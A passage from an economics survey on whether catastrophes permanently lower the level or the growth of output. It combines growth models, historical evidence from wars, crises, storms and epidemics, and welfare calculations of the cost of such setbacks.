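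Defenders of endogenous growth reply that research may produce steady growth within each product line, while the number of lines increases with the population, spreading researchers across more lines. If so, a lasting cut in research per line would lower growth for good. Jones and his co-authors studied individual crops, technologies and firms partly to test this idea, and found that ideas were getting harder to find in almost every case.

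If a catastrophe killed 30 percent of people everywhere, researchers included, then with β at 3, long-run income per person would be 11 percent below its old path. Total output would be 38 percent lower, mostly because there would be fewer people. The effect is much smaller if researchers flee to other countries and keep working. Jones warns against applying the equation to single countries, since Singapore and Luxembourg grow largely through ideas developed elsewhere.

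Losing knowledge is different from losing researchers. A design survives as long as one copy and somebody who can use it survive. Suppose a catastrophe nonetheless destroys 30 percent of technology but kills no researchers. In the semi-endogenous model with β at 3, technology growth jumps from 1 percent to 2.9 percent a year, and the gap between technology and its previous path shrinks to 12 percent after 25 years and 5 percent after 50. Trammell and Korinek also point out that growth accelerates when technology is below its steady path. In the endogenous model, where β is zero, growth stays at its previous rate and the 30 percent gap is permanent.

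Research can also decline without deaths, because firms cut it when sales fall or credit becomes scarce. Cerra and colleagues report an estimate that banking crises reduce research spending by 35 percent. If spending later recovers, the lost research permanently lowers the level of productivity, but not its growth rate, in the endogenous model, while in the semi-endogenous model productivity eventually returns to its old path.

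Firms may also delay adopting existing technologies. In one model that Cerra and colleagues review, these delays explain most of the slowdown in productivity after the 2008 financial crisis. Firms can catch up later if research has continued in the meantime.

### Damaged institutions

Courts, banks and public offices help move workers and capital to where they produce most. If these institutions work badly, the same machines, skills and ideas yield less output. Economists call this misallocation. Jones represents misallocation as a factor that multiplies technology and equals 1 when every resource is in its best use.

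He uses it to explain how productivity could decline for two decades in Italy and Spain without a loss of knowledge. He also estimates that declining discrimination against women and Black Americans improved the use of talent in the United States, adding 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Undoing those fifty years of improvement would lower output per worker by about 14 percent.

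In theory, the misallocation caused by broken institutions leaves a level scar. Once institutions stop getting worse, growth returns to its old rate, and if people repair them, the loss disappears. While institutions were still getting worse, the damage would look like a growth scar. But misallocation is only a rough stand-in for broken institutions. A state that can no longer enforce contracts or keep the peace might also lose its schools and laboratories, which would harm skills and research too.

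### Lasting fear of another disaster

People may also invest less after a catastrophe because they have learned that one can happen. Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2015), in *The Tail that Wags the Economy*, built a model of this for the 2008 financial crisis. People in the model don't know how likely extreme losses are, so they estimate the odds from past data. With American data from 1950 to 2007, they see almost no chance of losing more than a tenth of the value of capital in a year. With 2008 and 2009 added, they estimate the chance at about 2.5 percent.

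Lenders then charge more for the risk of bankruptcy, and firms invest and hire less. Capital settles 15 percent lower, labour 7.5 percent lower and output 10.6 percent lower. In a version of the model where people know the odds all along, the same losses set off an investment boom and the economy steadily recovers.

The fear lasts because people learn little about extreme years from ordinary ones. In Kozlowski and colleagues' model, output over the next thirty years was almost the same whether or not further crises could occur. Giving people a longer history that included a Great Depression made only a modest difference. A mild recession barely changed beliefs, and its effects faded. By this logic, a catastrophe without precedent would leave people more afraid than one they had thought likely.

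The evidence for the mechanism is suggestive. In 2014, stock option prices showed that investors were still paying to protect themselves against a crash, long after ordinary measures of market uncertainty had fallen. Kozlowski and colleagues concede that credit spreads, share prices and interest rates are consistent with their theory but do not distinguish it from others.

Their model predicts a lower level of output with no lasting change in growth. This does not quite fit the definition of a level scar, because productivity never falls. With their capital share of 0.4, the declines in capital and labour account for the whole loss of output. It is still scarring, because if a government rebuilt the missing capital, frightened owners would let it wear out again. The loss is permanent or nearly permanent, though a long enough run of quiet years would restore confidence.

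### What would have to stay broken

A single shock can permanently lower the level of productivity (a level scar), but a permanently lower growth rate (a growth scar) requires something that holds growth down in every later year. In the endogenous growth model, research effort would have to stay low for generations, even after people had rebuilt everything else and could afford more research.

Permanently lowering growth is harder in the semi-endogenous model. Trammell and Korinek show that a one-time change in the number of researchers does not affect long-run growth, but a change in that number's growth rate does. With β at 3, lowering that rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year would lower long-run growth in income per person by about 0.17 percentage points.

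Growth would stop altogether only if research effort stopped growing. *The End of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows that in standard models, living standards stagnate if the population keeps shrinking. A catastrophe that pushed birth rates below replacement for good could have this effect. But birth rates in rich countries are already below replacement, so the world might have stagnated even without one. Research by machines could remove the dependence on population, and growth would then stop only if the supply of machines stopped growing too.

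Pessimism can also hold growth down. Cerra and colleagues describe a model in which firms innovate little because they expect weak demand, and the lack of innovation keeps demand weak. The central bank cannot help because interest rates are already at zero. Growth stays low until expectations change. It then returns to normal, but the economy does not make up the lost growth.

### Hard cases

Suppose growth falls from 2 to 1 percent for ten years and then returns to 2 percent. Output ends up 9 percent below its old path and stays there. If the cause was lower productivity growth, the economy has a level scar, although during the slump its figures looked just like those of a growth scar. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2020), in *Disasters Everywhere*, use a statistical version of this path:

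growth in year t = g + β_h + random noise

Here g is normal growth and β_h, unrelated to the β above, is the extra effect h years after the recession begins. The sum of these effects is the lasting gap. The equation allows a recovery, because later effects can be positive, but it rules out a growth scar by assuming that the effects stop after a set number of years.

A lost technology that people later rediscover is harder to classify. Suppose a catastrophe destroys all knowledge of a manufacturing process, and productivity is 5 percent lower for forty years until somebody finds the documents. Productivity then returns to its old path, so the loss was temporary, though almost anyone would have called it a level scar in year 39. If researchers had instead spent five years reinventing the process, they would have had less time for new ideas. In the endogenous model, the economy would remain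 behind by the progress they had missed, even with the technology restored.

An unrepaired loss of capital can produce the same output path as a level scar. In the first example economy, which has no population growth, losing 27 percent of capital lowers output from 100 to 90. If people then reduce saving from 21 to 17 percent of output, capital never catches up and output stays 10 percent below its old path. A fall in productivity of just under 7 percent also lowers output by 10 percent once capital has adjusted.

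Data on capital and its returns can distinguish an unrepaired capital loss from a level scar. After the unrepaired loss, capital is 2.4 times output and an extra unit of it yields 13.7 percent a year. After the economy has fully adjusted to the level scar, capital is 3 times output and an extra unit yields the same 11.1 percent as before the catastrophe. Scarce capital with high returns therefore suggests that people could rebuild but that fear, poor access to credit or low saving is stopping them.

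The comparison works less well in practice when new technology comes built into new machines, because a fall in investment then shows up partly as a fall in measured productivity. It fails completely in an AK model if capital includes skills and know-how, because losing know-how then counts as losing capital.

Output may also be low because people are buying too little, even though productive capacity is intact. The economist Mason suggests using inflation and unemployment to distinguish this from a loss of capacity. A lasting loss of capacity should raise inflation and lower unemployment, since fewer workers are available, while a lasting lack of demand should lower inflation and raise unemployment.

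### Why a short record often cannot settle it

Ordinary fluctuations easily hide the differences between these paths. In the peacetime data that Jordà and colleagues use, from 17 advanced economies since 1870, GDP per person grew by about 2 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. If each year's fluctuation is independent and the old growth rate is known exactly, it would take about 210 years after a catastrophe to establish a half-point fall in growth with 95 percent confidence. In an economy with a standard deviation of 2 points, it would still take 64 years.

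A scar that lowers the level of output by 10 percent is larger but also hard to confirm. If ordinary shocks have permanent effects, their combined effect on the level of output over 25 years has a standard deviation of about 18 percent.

Economists have spent decades testing whether output has a unit root, meaning that shocks push it onto a new path with no tendency to return, but the tests have not settled the question. In 1982 Nelson and Plosser could not reject a unit root for 13 of 14 American economic series. But as Cerra and colleagues explain, such tests are poor at detecting a return to trend that takes decades. A later analysis of the same series found a unit root in 7 under one set of starting assumptions, while 11 appeared to return to trend under another set.

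Measuring losses against the old growth trend may overstate the damage from a catastrophe. Jones attributes only 0.3 of the 2 percentage points of annual American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more schooling, more people in work, better use of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can increase forever. If growth slowed to 1.5 percent after a catastrophe, some of that slowdown might have happened anyway.

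Researchers can use data from many countries to average out unrelated shocks and compare damaged economies with undamaged ones, but they could do neither after a worldwide catastrophe.

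## What wars, crises, epidemics and storms show about recovery

No single country has had enough disasters to show how economies recover from them, so economists pool records from many countries. Wars destroyed buildings and killed people, banking crises left machines intact, and epidemics killed people but left their tools and houses intact. Comparing what followed each kind of disaster is the closest economists have come to testing the growth models.

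### The largest collapses of the twentieth century

Much of this research starts from Barro's list of 60 falls in GDP per person of at least 15 percent, in 35 countries during the twentieth century. The two world wars and the Great Depression account for 47 of them. Gourio (2007), in *Disasters and Recoveries*, followed GDP per person after 57 of these falls, leaving out three that were too recent. At the lowest point, it was on average 29.8 percent below its previous peak. It then grew by 11.1 percent in one year, compared with an average of 2 percent a year in these countries over the whole period. Five years after the lowest point, it was only 6.1 percent below the old peak. Gourio concluded that countries very quickly regain at least half of the GDP per person lost in a typical disaster.

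He acknowledged that comparing with the old peak ignores trend growth, which is hard to define for countries with such erratic histories. The table adds trend growth of 2 percent a year and assumes that the fall took four years. This puts the average loss at the lowest point at 35 percent, the same as Barro's figure after his own adjustment for trend growth. The last two columns cover the 27 falls of more than 25 percent.

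| Years after lowest point | Percent below old peak, all | Percent below trend, all | Percent below old peak, largest | Percent below trend, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 35 | 42 | 46 |
| 1 | 23 | 30 | 33 | 39 |
| 2 | 17 | 26 | 24 | 33 |
| 3 | 14 | 25 | 20 | 31 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 13 | 28 |

The rebound closes about two fifths of the gap to the trend in five years, though it seems to close four fifths when the gap is measured from the old peak. Some of the early growth is also guaranteed by measuring from the lowest point, since output has to rise after it.

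Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues (2010), in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters*, built trend growth into their estimates. They used annual consumption data for 24 countries, starting between 1890 and 1914 and ending in 2006, and split consumption into three parts:

log C = potential + disaster gap + noise

In Nakamura and colleagues' model, each year of a disaster permanently changes potential consumption, usually lowering it. It also pushes actual consumption below potential, and this gap then shrinks by a fixed fraction every year. On average, a disaster year lowered consumption by about 11 percent in the short run but only 2.5 percent in the long run. They suggest that the temporary part could come from destroyed structures, war spending and weak banks, and the permanent part from lost research time or changed institutions. That would match the distinction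 between capital loss and scarring, but consumption data alone cannot confirm their interpretation.

One study identified 53 disasters, which lasted about six years on average. Consumption fell to 29 percent below its trend and eventually settled 14 percent below it, recovering about half of the loss.

Outcomes varied widely around the average. World War II permanently lowered French consumption by only about 7 percent, which was typical of Europe. In the model, South Korea went through one long disaster from 1940 to 1960, with a permanent loss of 48 percent. American consumption fell 26 percent below trend in the Great Depression and recovered only to 14 percent below. Given this spread, someone at the start of a disaster could not rule out that consumption would still be less than half its expected level 20 years later.

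Two features of the model may exaggerate the permanent share. Nakamura and colleagues capped the persistence of the disaster gap so that the gap has to halve in less than seven years. In the Solow economy with a capital share of one third, the gap takes about 13 years to halve, and part of such a slow recovery would appear in the model as permanent loss. Nakamura and colleagues also let each country's trend growth change in 1946 and again in 1973. The 25 years of rapid growth after World War II therefore appear as a faster trend, although part of that growth may have been rebuilding.

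In this sample, the average disaster left a permanent level loss, but trend growth showed no systematic tendency to rise or fall afterward. Many countries grew quickly for decades after World War II, but not after World War I or the Depression.

### Barro's case for permanent losses

Barro, one of Nakamura's co-authors, had earlier argued for treating disasters as permanent. His test, the variance ratio, does not require identifying the disasters. It divides the variance of growth over 20 years by 20 times the variance over one year. If every shock moves output permanently, uncertainty accumulates and the ratio is 1. If output always returns to a fixed trend, losses and later gains cancel out, and the ratio falls towards zero as the span lengthens.

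Barro found an average ratio of 1.22 over 20 years and 1.30 over 30 years for GDP per person in 19 rich countries from 1870 to 2005. The medians were 1.00 and 0.96. The United States had the lowest ratios, 0.42 and 0.38. After the Depression and World War II, American GDP per person happened to return roughly to the trend lines from before 1930 and 1914. Most other countries did not return to their earlier trends, so economists who looked only at American data found far more recovery than was usual.

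Barro's average variance ratios are strong evidence against a full return to trend, but they fit a recovery of half the loss about as well as no recovery. In Nakamura and colleagues' estimates, the typical disaster brings six years of decline and then a rebound that regains about half the loss. If such disasters were the only shocks, the variance ratio would be about 1.3 over 20 years and 1.1 over 30 years, because many of those spans end before the rebound is complete. If the rebound regained everything at the same speed, the ratios would be about 0.7 and 0.5.

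The American exception also depends on whether one measures GDP or consumption. In a 2022 revision of their work on recessions, Jordà and colleagues calculated variance ratios for consumption. The American ratio was 2.2 over 20 years and 4.1 over 30 years. Over 30 years, Sweden's was 0.9 and Italy's was 12.1. Ratios far above 1 mean that periods of fast or slow growth last for decades, as the postwar boom did, and these periods need not be related to disasters. A 135-year record also contains only four separate 30-year spans.

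### Wars since 1945

The world wars killed people and destroyed capital and institutions in many countries at once. Later wars were usually more local, so researchers can compare the countries that fought them with countries that stayed at peace.

*Macroeconomics of War and Recovery* (Balima, Ladreit and colleagues, 2026) covers 194 countries from 1946 to 2024, with 170 outbreaks of conflict and 158 endings. It compares each country that entered a conflict only with countries that had none during the same window. In older methods, the comparison group could include countries about to go to war, which makes the damage look smaller.

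Balima and colleagues found that output fell by about 3 percent when a conflict began and was about 7 percent lower within five years, with the loss still visible after ten. Using the same method for other shocks, they found that conflicts typically reduced output more than banking, currency or debt crises did, and more than severe natural disasters. Their estimate is about half that of an earlier study of 145 countries, and they think the difference in method may explain this.

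When peace held after a war, output rose gradually but regained only a modest part of what had been lost. People went back to work, but capital and productivity stayed low. Output did not recover at all if fighting resumed.

In the Solow model, investment should lead the recovery because scarce capital earns a high return. To find out why it did not do so after conflicts, Balima and colleagues matched conflict locations with firms' accounts and compared firms more and less exposed to the fighting in the same country and year. Surviving firms hired somewhat more workers after the fighting ended, but their capital stayed depressed and their productivity barely improved. Exporters and firms with strong balance sheets did better, while firms that lacked finance remained short of capital.

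This looks like an unrepaired capital loss, but productivity also stayed low, so there may be a level scar too. Either way, the Solow model overstates how fast a country recovers when its banks and investors no longer function normally.

Researchers disagree about how much civil wars damage output. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partly rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. Mueller (2012), in a published comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, argued that their coding of civil wars misrepresented the damage. After he corrected it, the average civil war reduced output by 18 percent, more than any other type of crisis Cerra and Saxena had studied. Balima and colleagues' 7 percent figure is not directly comparable because it covers conflicts of every intensity and only the first five years.

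### Financial crises and ordinary recessions

A banking crisis destroys no buildings or machines, so if output stays low for decades afterward, the cause must be lower productivity, fewer people at work, or investment that firms cancelled during the crisis and never made up.

Cerra and Saxena's 2008 paper covered up to 190 countries. In a later summary for the IMF, they reported that output stayed about 5 percent lower after a balance of payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency. It stayed 10 percent lower after a banking crisis and 15 percent lower when both happened together. Using data from 1974 to 2012, they extended the finding to every type of recession, including those that began abroad or with small policy mistakes.

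Economists usually produce such estimates by measuring how growth responds to a crisis over a few years and extrapolating the rest of the path. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, showed that the result is very sensitive to errors in the assumed growth process. They instead estimated the loss separately for each year after the crisis, and corrected a bias that arises when this method also allows for permanent differences between countries. Using data for 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, they still found that an average banking crisis reduced output by around 10 percent, with little sign of recovery. The two methods are quite different but give nearly the same estimate for banking crises.

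If output was unsustainably high before a crisis, a trend line drawn through those years would be too high, and a return to normal would look like a permanent loss even if the crisis did no lasting damage. Cerra and Saxena reply that countries do not typically boom before crises and recessions.

They see a larger danger in estimating the trend after a crisis. Statisticians often estimate potential output by smoothing actual output, which lowers the trend by including the weak years that followed the crisis. In the United States, the gap between actual and potential GDP closed after 2008 because economists kept lowering their estimates of potential. The economy therefore appeared to have recovered, although output had never returned to the path expected before the crisis.

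Milton Friedman had seen the opposite pattern in earlier data. According to Cerra and colleagues, he observed that the depth of a recession predicts the strength of the recovery after it, while the length of an expansion does little to predict the next recession. He compared the economy to a string stretched along the underside of a board. Each recession plucks the string down, and it springs back to the board. If he was right, ordinary recessions should leave no permanent loss.

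Jordà and colleagues tested this with their peacetime data. Anyone who picks out the years just before a recession will find that output falls afterwards, even if growth is random. To account for this selection effect, they simulated economies with purely random growth, picked out the peaks by the same rule, and measured how far output fell. In the simulations, GDP per person dropped about 4 percent below trend in the first year and stayed there. In the real data, average GDP per person was also about 4 percent below trend after one year, but nearly 9 percent below after ten.

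After peacetime disasters of the size that Barro counted, GDP per person was about 22 percent below trend in the sixth year and 18 percent below in the tenth. This is a much weaker rebound than Nakamura and colleagues report. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the wars, after which many European countries recovered strongly. Another part comes from averaging across disasters of different lengths, since in any given year some countries are already recovering while others are still declining. As Nakamura and colleagues point out, the average path therefore falls much less than countries do on average at their own low points, and the loss looks more permanent than it was in most countries.

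Jordà and colleagues also separated smaller recessions by cause. After ten years, recessions with a financial crisis had lowered GDP per person by 6 percent more than chance would explain, and the others by 4 percent. The difference was larger in the eighth year, when the losses were nearly 8 percent and under 4 percent respectively.

Their own revision is a reason for caution about these smaller figures. In the 2020 version, recessions other than disasters lowered consumption after ten years by almost 7 percent more than chance would explain. In the 2022 version, which used a new test and newer data, the figure was 2 percent. Both versions showed a loss, and data from after World War II alone also show one of about 3 percent. But a modeller looking for the scarring effect of an ordinary recession could find either number, depending on the version.

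### Bombed cities and dismissed scientists

National statistics mix the loss of buildings with the loss of people. Researchers can sometimes separate the two by comparing places within one country.

Cities have recovered well from bombing. Nakamura and colleagues cite *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002), which studies Japanese cities before and after World War II. Allied bombing destroyed some of them almost completely and left others nearly untouched. The typical bombed city regained its former size relative to other cities within about 15 years.

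In *The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 Vietnamese districts and found that heavy bombing had no detectable effect on poverty, consumption, infrastructure, literacy or population density by 2002. A simple comparison could be misleading if the American military bombed poorer or richer districts more heavily, so Miguel and Roland also used each district's distance from the border between North and South Vietnam to help predict how many bombs fell there.

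Both results fit the Solow model, but they don't measure losses that the whole country shared. If the war made every Vietnamese district 20 percent poorer, the bombed districts could catch up with their neighbours while the country stayed far below its old path. People and money could also move into bombed areas from less damaged places.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger 2016) compares how losing scientists and losing buildings affected the scientific output of German universities. The Nazi government dismissed many scientists, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. The size of a department's losses had little to do with its scientific prospects, so the two events come close to an experiment. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and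 equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and this effect did not last.

Per percentage point lost, the loss of people initially did four times as much damage as the loss of physical capital, and only the damage from losing people lasted. Of the studies here, this one gives the clearest support for distinguishing capital loss from scarring. But it covers university science, where a few people do much of the work and a mathematician can manage without a laboratory. A power company might depend much more on its equipment. Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their research abroad, so the loss to German departments was greater than the loss to the world's knowledge.

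The war in Ukraine has again hurt both scientists and the buildings they work in. Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10 percent fewer papers, and that about 5 percent of the most prolific ones were publishing with a foreign affiliation. The fighting had damaged 22 percent of the top universities. If the German pattern holds, the return of scientists will matter more in the long run than the damage to buildings.

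### Storms

Tropical cyclones mostly destroy houses, roads and other capital, and they are frequent enough that researchers have thousands of cases to study. If people always rebuilt lost capital, national income should return to its pre-storm path within a few decades.

Hsiang and Jina reconstructed each country's exposure to cyclones from 1950 to 2008 and followed income per person afterwards. Income fell below its earlier trend after a cyclone and had not recovered 20 years later. Twenty years after a storm among the worst tenth, it was 7.4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The loss built up over about fifteen years, during which growth was roughly half a percentage point a year lower.

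Other economists have found much smaller effects. Manuelli and Vizcaino cite a 2014 review by Kousky, who concluded from many studies that natural disasters have only a modest economic impact. They also cite Skidmore and Toya, who found in 2002 that countries with more disasters grew faster.

Skidmore and Toya compare countries that face frequent disasters with countries that do not, so their finding doesn't measure the effect of a single disaster. Countries with frequent storms might grow faster because people there invest in other things or save more, even if each storm leaves them poorer than if it had missed them.

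Money for rebuilding probably explains more of the disagreement. Deryugina found that American areas struck by hurricanes received emergency aid and insurance payments roughly equal to the damage, and that the storms had a negligible effect on income. Comparing countries, von Peter and co-authors found that insured losses had no significant effect on growth, while uninsured losses lowered it. Manuelli and Vizcaino warn that measured losses are a very noisy measure of actual losses. Rich countries also buy more insurance, so some of the apparent benefit of insurance may come from being rich.

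Studies disagree on whether a country's income affects how much cyclones reduce its growth. Berlemann and Wenzel found that cyclones reduce growth sharply in poor countries and hardly at all in rich ones. Hsiang and Jina found no significant difference between countries above and below the median income, although Manuelli and Vizcaino think that split may be too coarse to reveal one.

If Hsiang and Jina are right, an event that destroys mainly capital can lower output for at least 20 years, even though engineers know how to rebuild. A Solow economy could follow the same path if investment were diverted into replacing homes, so their result does not show that the economy follows an AK model.

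### Epidemics

An epidemic raises the amount of capital per worker, whereas a bombing campaign lowers it. Suppose an epidemic kills 5 percent of workers and 5 percent of everyone else in the example economy. Because the survivors have more equipment each, output falls by only 3.4 percent, and output per person rises by 1.7 percent. An extra unit of capital now yields 10.7 percent a year instead of 11.1, so people invest less than they would have. Over the following decades, output per person returns to its old path, while total output falls to 5 percent below its old path and stays there unless the population recovers.

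Jordà, Singh and Taylor (2020), in *Longer-Run Economic Consequences of Pandemics*, looked for this pattern in European data going back to the fourteenth century. Real interest rates stayed low for decades after pandemics that killed at least 100,000 people, but not after wars. A surplus of capital after pandemics and a shortage after wars would explain the difference, though pandemics would also have lowered rates if frightened survivors saved more.

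The influenza of 1918 and 1919 killed millions with little visible effect on GDP, which fits the model's small initial losses. But it came at the end of a world war, and Nakamura and colleagues' model merges the two into a single American disaster lasting from 1914 to 1922. Consumption data cannot show how much of the damage the disease caused.

COVID-19 fits the model less well because it killed a far smaller share of workers than the epidemics of earlier centuries, and most of the economic damage came from closed businesses, interrupted schooling and lost demand. The 2020 World Bank paper *Implications of Major Adverse Events on Productivity* warned that the pandemic could have a large and persistent effect on global productivity, by analogy with earlier wars, financial crises and natural disasters, which had often lowered both the level and the growth of output.

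Checking that forecast is hard because the pandemic reached nearly every economy within months, leaving few unaffected economies for comparison. Economists can compare output with forecasts made before 2020, but the difference also includes the effects of later events, such as the energy shock after Russia invaded Ukraine, and may also reflect errors in the forecasts.

### Outside help, missing countries and very large losses

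Most of the countries in these studies recovered in a largely undamaged world. Ukraine lost much of its export income in 2022, but according to Balima and colleagues, aid, grants and remittances gave it a temporary current account surplus. Even the disasters economists call global spared many countries. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a country has a 62 percent chance of entering a disaster when a world disaster begins, which leaves more than a third of countries able to sell machinery, lend money and continue research. Recovery from a catastrophe that damaged every country could be slower than any recovery in the data.

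There are also very few cases of extreme loss. Ten of the falls in Gourio's sample exceeded 40 percent, and all ten happened during World War II. Any estimate of how economies recover from losses of that size therefore rests on a single war that happened to be followed by a quarter-century of exceptional growth. France and South Korea came out of that period so differently that an average of the two would not describe either country. The 53 disasters in Nakamura and colleagues' sample amount to far fewer than 53 independent observations, since most of them belong to the two world wars or the Depression.

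The data for the worst years are often poor. Gourio's figures come from Angus Maddison's historical estimates, and Nakamura and colleagues complain that Maddison tended to fill wartime gaps by interpolating between the years he had. Interpolation can hide the depth of a collapse and make the recovery look smoother than it was. Nakamura and colleagues used better consumption data, but had to assume that disasters have the same average size and duration in every country and period.

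Their sample also includes only countries with unbroken annual data since before World War I, so it omits any country that broke apart or whose government could no longer collect statistics. Jordà and colleagues study only advanced economies, which are by definition countries that eventually became rich. The firm records that Balima and colleagues use have a similar gap, because a firm that closed for good during the war has no recovery to measure. The missing countries and firms probably did worse than those that remained, so the published averages likely make recovery look more common and more complete than it was.

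## What one setback costs under each description

Historical evidence does not show whether an economy would regain all, half or none of its losses after a worldwide catastrophe. How much this uncertainty matters depends on how much the outcomes differ in cost.

### From a path to a percentage

Logarithmic utility, the case of γ = 1 in the welfare formula, keeps the calculation short. Under it, losing 10 percent of consumption lowers a person's welfare by the same amount at any level of income. Let D(t) be the log loss in year t, meaning the natural logarithm of consumption on the old path divided by consumption on the new one. A 30 percent loss gives ln(1/0.7), or 0.357. With a discount rate of r, the consumption equivalent λ solves

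−ln(1 − λ) = ∫ r · e^(−r·t) · D(t) dt

where the integral runs from the disaster onwards. The weights r · e^(−r·t) add up to 1, so the right-hand side is an average of the losses in all future years, with more weight on the early ones.

After a permanent level loss of x, the log loss is the same every year, so its average equals the loss in any one year. The consumption equivalent is therefore x at any discount rate.

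If the gap closes at rate k, the log loss in year t is the initial log loss times e^(−k·t). Its average is the initial log loss multiplied by

r / (r + k)

If growth is permanently lower by h, the log loss is h · t, which averages h/r. The consumption equivalent is

1 − e^(−h/r)

The table gives the cost as a percentage of consumption, assuming that people consume a constant fraction of output and that the gap closes at the Solow model's rates. Those rates are 5.3 percent a year with a capital share of one third and 2.7 percent with a share of two thirds.

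| Setback | r = 5% | r = 2% | r = 1% | r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of capital lost, capital share one third | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 30% of capital lost, capital share two thirds | 14 | 10 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 30% of capital lost, AK model | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Productivity 30% lower, capital share one third | 36 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Growth half a point lower for good | 10 | 22 | 39 | 99 |

At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same destroyed capital costs nearly ten times as much in the AK model as in the Solow model with a capital share of one third. At 1 percent, it costs 16 times as much. A level scar that lowers productivity by 30 percent costs more than 30 percent because it also reduces investment, and therefore capital.

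Population growth affects which column applies. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that if society adds up the welfare of everyone alive, population growth of n lowers the effective discount rate from ρ to ρ − n. A society that discounts at 2 percent while its population grows by 1 percent should therefore use the column for 1 percent.

A disaster followed by partial recovery costs slightly more than the permanent loss alone. In the average disaster that Nakamura and colleagues found, consumption fell to 29 percent below trend, then recovered to 14 percent below. If the temporary part of the loss halves every seven years and the discount rate is 2 percent, the discounted loss is about 17 percent of trend consumption, not counting the years of decline. The permanent part accounts for 14 of those 17 points.

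### Why the ranking changes

With a capital share of two thirds, the economy slowly repairs a loss of capital. A growth scar of half a point costs more than this repaired loss at discount rates below 3.6 percent, and more than twice as much at 2 percent. It costs more than the permanent capital loss in the AK model only at rates below 1.4 percent.

This happens because a repaired loss is largest at the start and then shrinks, so giving more weight to later years lowers its cost. A growth scar starts at zero and keeps widening. Its cost equals the size of the gap in year 1/r, where r is the discount rate. That is year 20 at a rate of 5 percent, year 50 at 2 percent and year 100 at 1 percent.

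More than half of the 39 percent cost in the table depends on growth still being slow after year 50, and nobody has evidence for those years. If the slowdown of half a percentage point ended after fifty years, without any catch-up, it would cost 15 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent and 18 percent at 1 percent.

Even a small chance of a growth scar can matter more than the lost capital. Suppose a disaster destroys 30 percent of capital in the Solow economy with a capital share of one third, and has a one in twenty chance of also lowering growth permanently by half a percentage point. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the chance of a scar adds about 2.5 percentage points to the expected cost, while the lost capital adds 2. At a discount rate of 2 percent, the chance of a scar adds just over 1 point and the lost capital adds 3.

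### Setbacks measured as delay

A permanent percentage loss can also be described as a delay. An economy that grows at rate g and loses x reaches each level of consumption

ln(1 / (1 − x)) / g

years late. For a 30 percent loss, this is 18 years at a growth rate of 2 percent and under 4 years at 10 percent. The consumption equivalent is 30 percent in both cases, because four years of growth at 10 percent achieve as much as 18 years at 2 percent.

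A delay can also be converted into a percentage loss. A ten-year delay lowers consumption by 18 percent in an economy growing at 2 percent, and by 63 percent in one growing at 10 percent. To measure the cost of a catastrophe that would "set the world back ten years," one therefore also needs the growth rate.

Suppose AI has raised growth to 10 percent a year, and a catastrophe pushes it back to 2 percent for ten years before it returns to 10. If growth is lower by h for T years, the average log loss is

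h · (1 − e^(−r·T)) / r

With a discount rate of 2 percent, this gives a cost of about 52 percent. The economy ends up 55 percent below its old path, or eight years behind. This can happen without the loss of any machines, and people are still 22 percent richer at the end of the decade-long slump than at the start, which is ordinary growth by past standards.

The cost exists only if growth would have stayed at 10 percent without the setback, and its size depends on whether the economy catches up. If growth rose above 10 percent after the slump and closed a twentieth of the remaining gap each year, perhaps because research had continued, the cost would fall from 52 to about 23 percent.

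### When richer people gain less from growth

Logarithmic utility may overstate the value of lost growth. With γ above 1, an extra 10 percent of consumption adds less to the welfare of a rich person than of a poor one. If consumption would have grown at rate g, the weight on a percentage loss t years ahead shrinks at

r + (γ − 1) · g

instead of r. Future people are richer, so their percentage losses count for less. The cost of a growth scar becomes

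1 − [1 − (γ − 1)·h / (r + (γ − 1)·g)]^(1/(γ−1))

The next table uses a discount rate of 2 percent. Without the setback, consumption per person would grow by 2 percent a year in the first four rows and by 10 percent in the last.

| Setback | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of capital lost, capital share one third | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 30% of capital lost, capital share two thirds | 10 | 13 | 15 |
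| 30% of capital lost, AK model | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Growth half a point lower for good | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| Growth of 2 instead of 10 percent for ten years | 52 | 40 | 33 |

Making the utility function more curved (raising γ) more than halves the cost of the growth scar. It raises the cost of losses that people repair, because those losses fall on the earlier, poorer years. In an economy that would have grown by 10 percent, a half-point growth scar still costs 22 percent under logarithmic utility but only 4 percent with γ at 2.

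Jones's conclusions about how much danger society should accept for faster growth depend on the same property. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, however much people consume. Jones adds a constant to the utility formula so that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, utility today is then 6 and the ceiling is 7. Even infinite consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better, so losing growth cannot reduce utility very much. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and each doubling of consumption adds as much as the last.

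When the path is known, only the intertemporal elasticity of substitution matters, and Barro's value of 2 corresponds to a γ of one half. The loss from the growth scar would then be 36 percent with a discount rate of 2 percent, or 11 percent with Barro's own rate of 5.2 percent.

A consumption equivalent can also hide who bears the loss. With γ at 2, losing 30 percent of consumption reduces a person's welfare ten times as much if they have a tenth of the income, but the consumption equivalent is 30 percent in both cases. Jones makes a related point about the benefits of AI, that poor people would reasonably accept larger gambles for faster growth because additional consumption is worth more to them.

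### As the discount rate approaches zero

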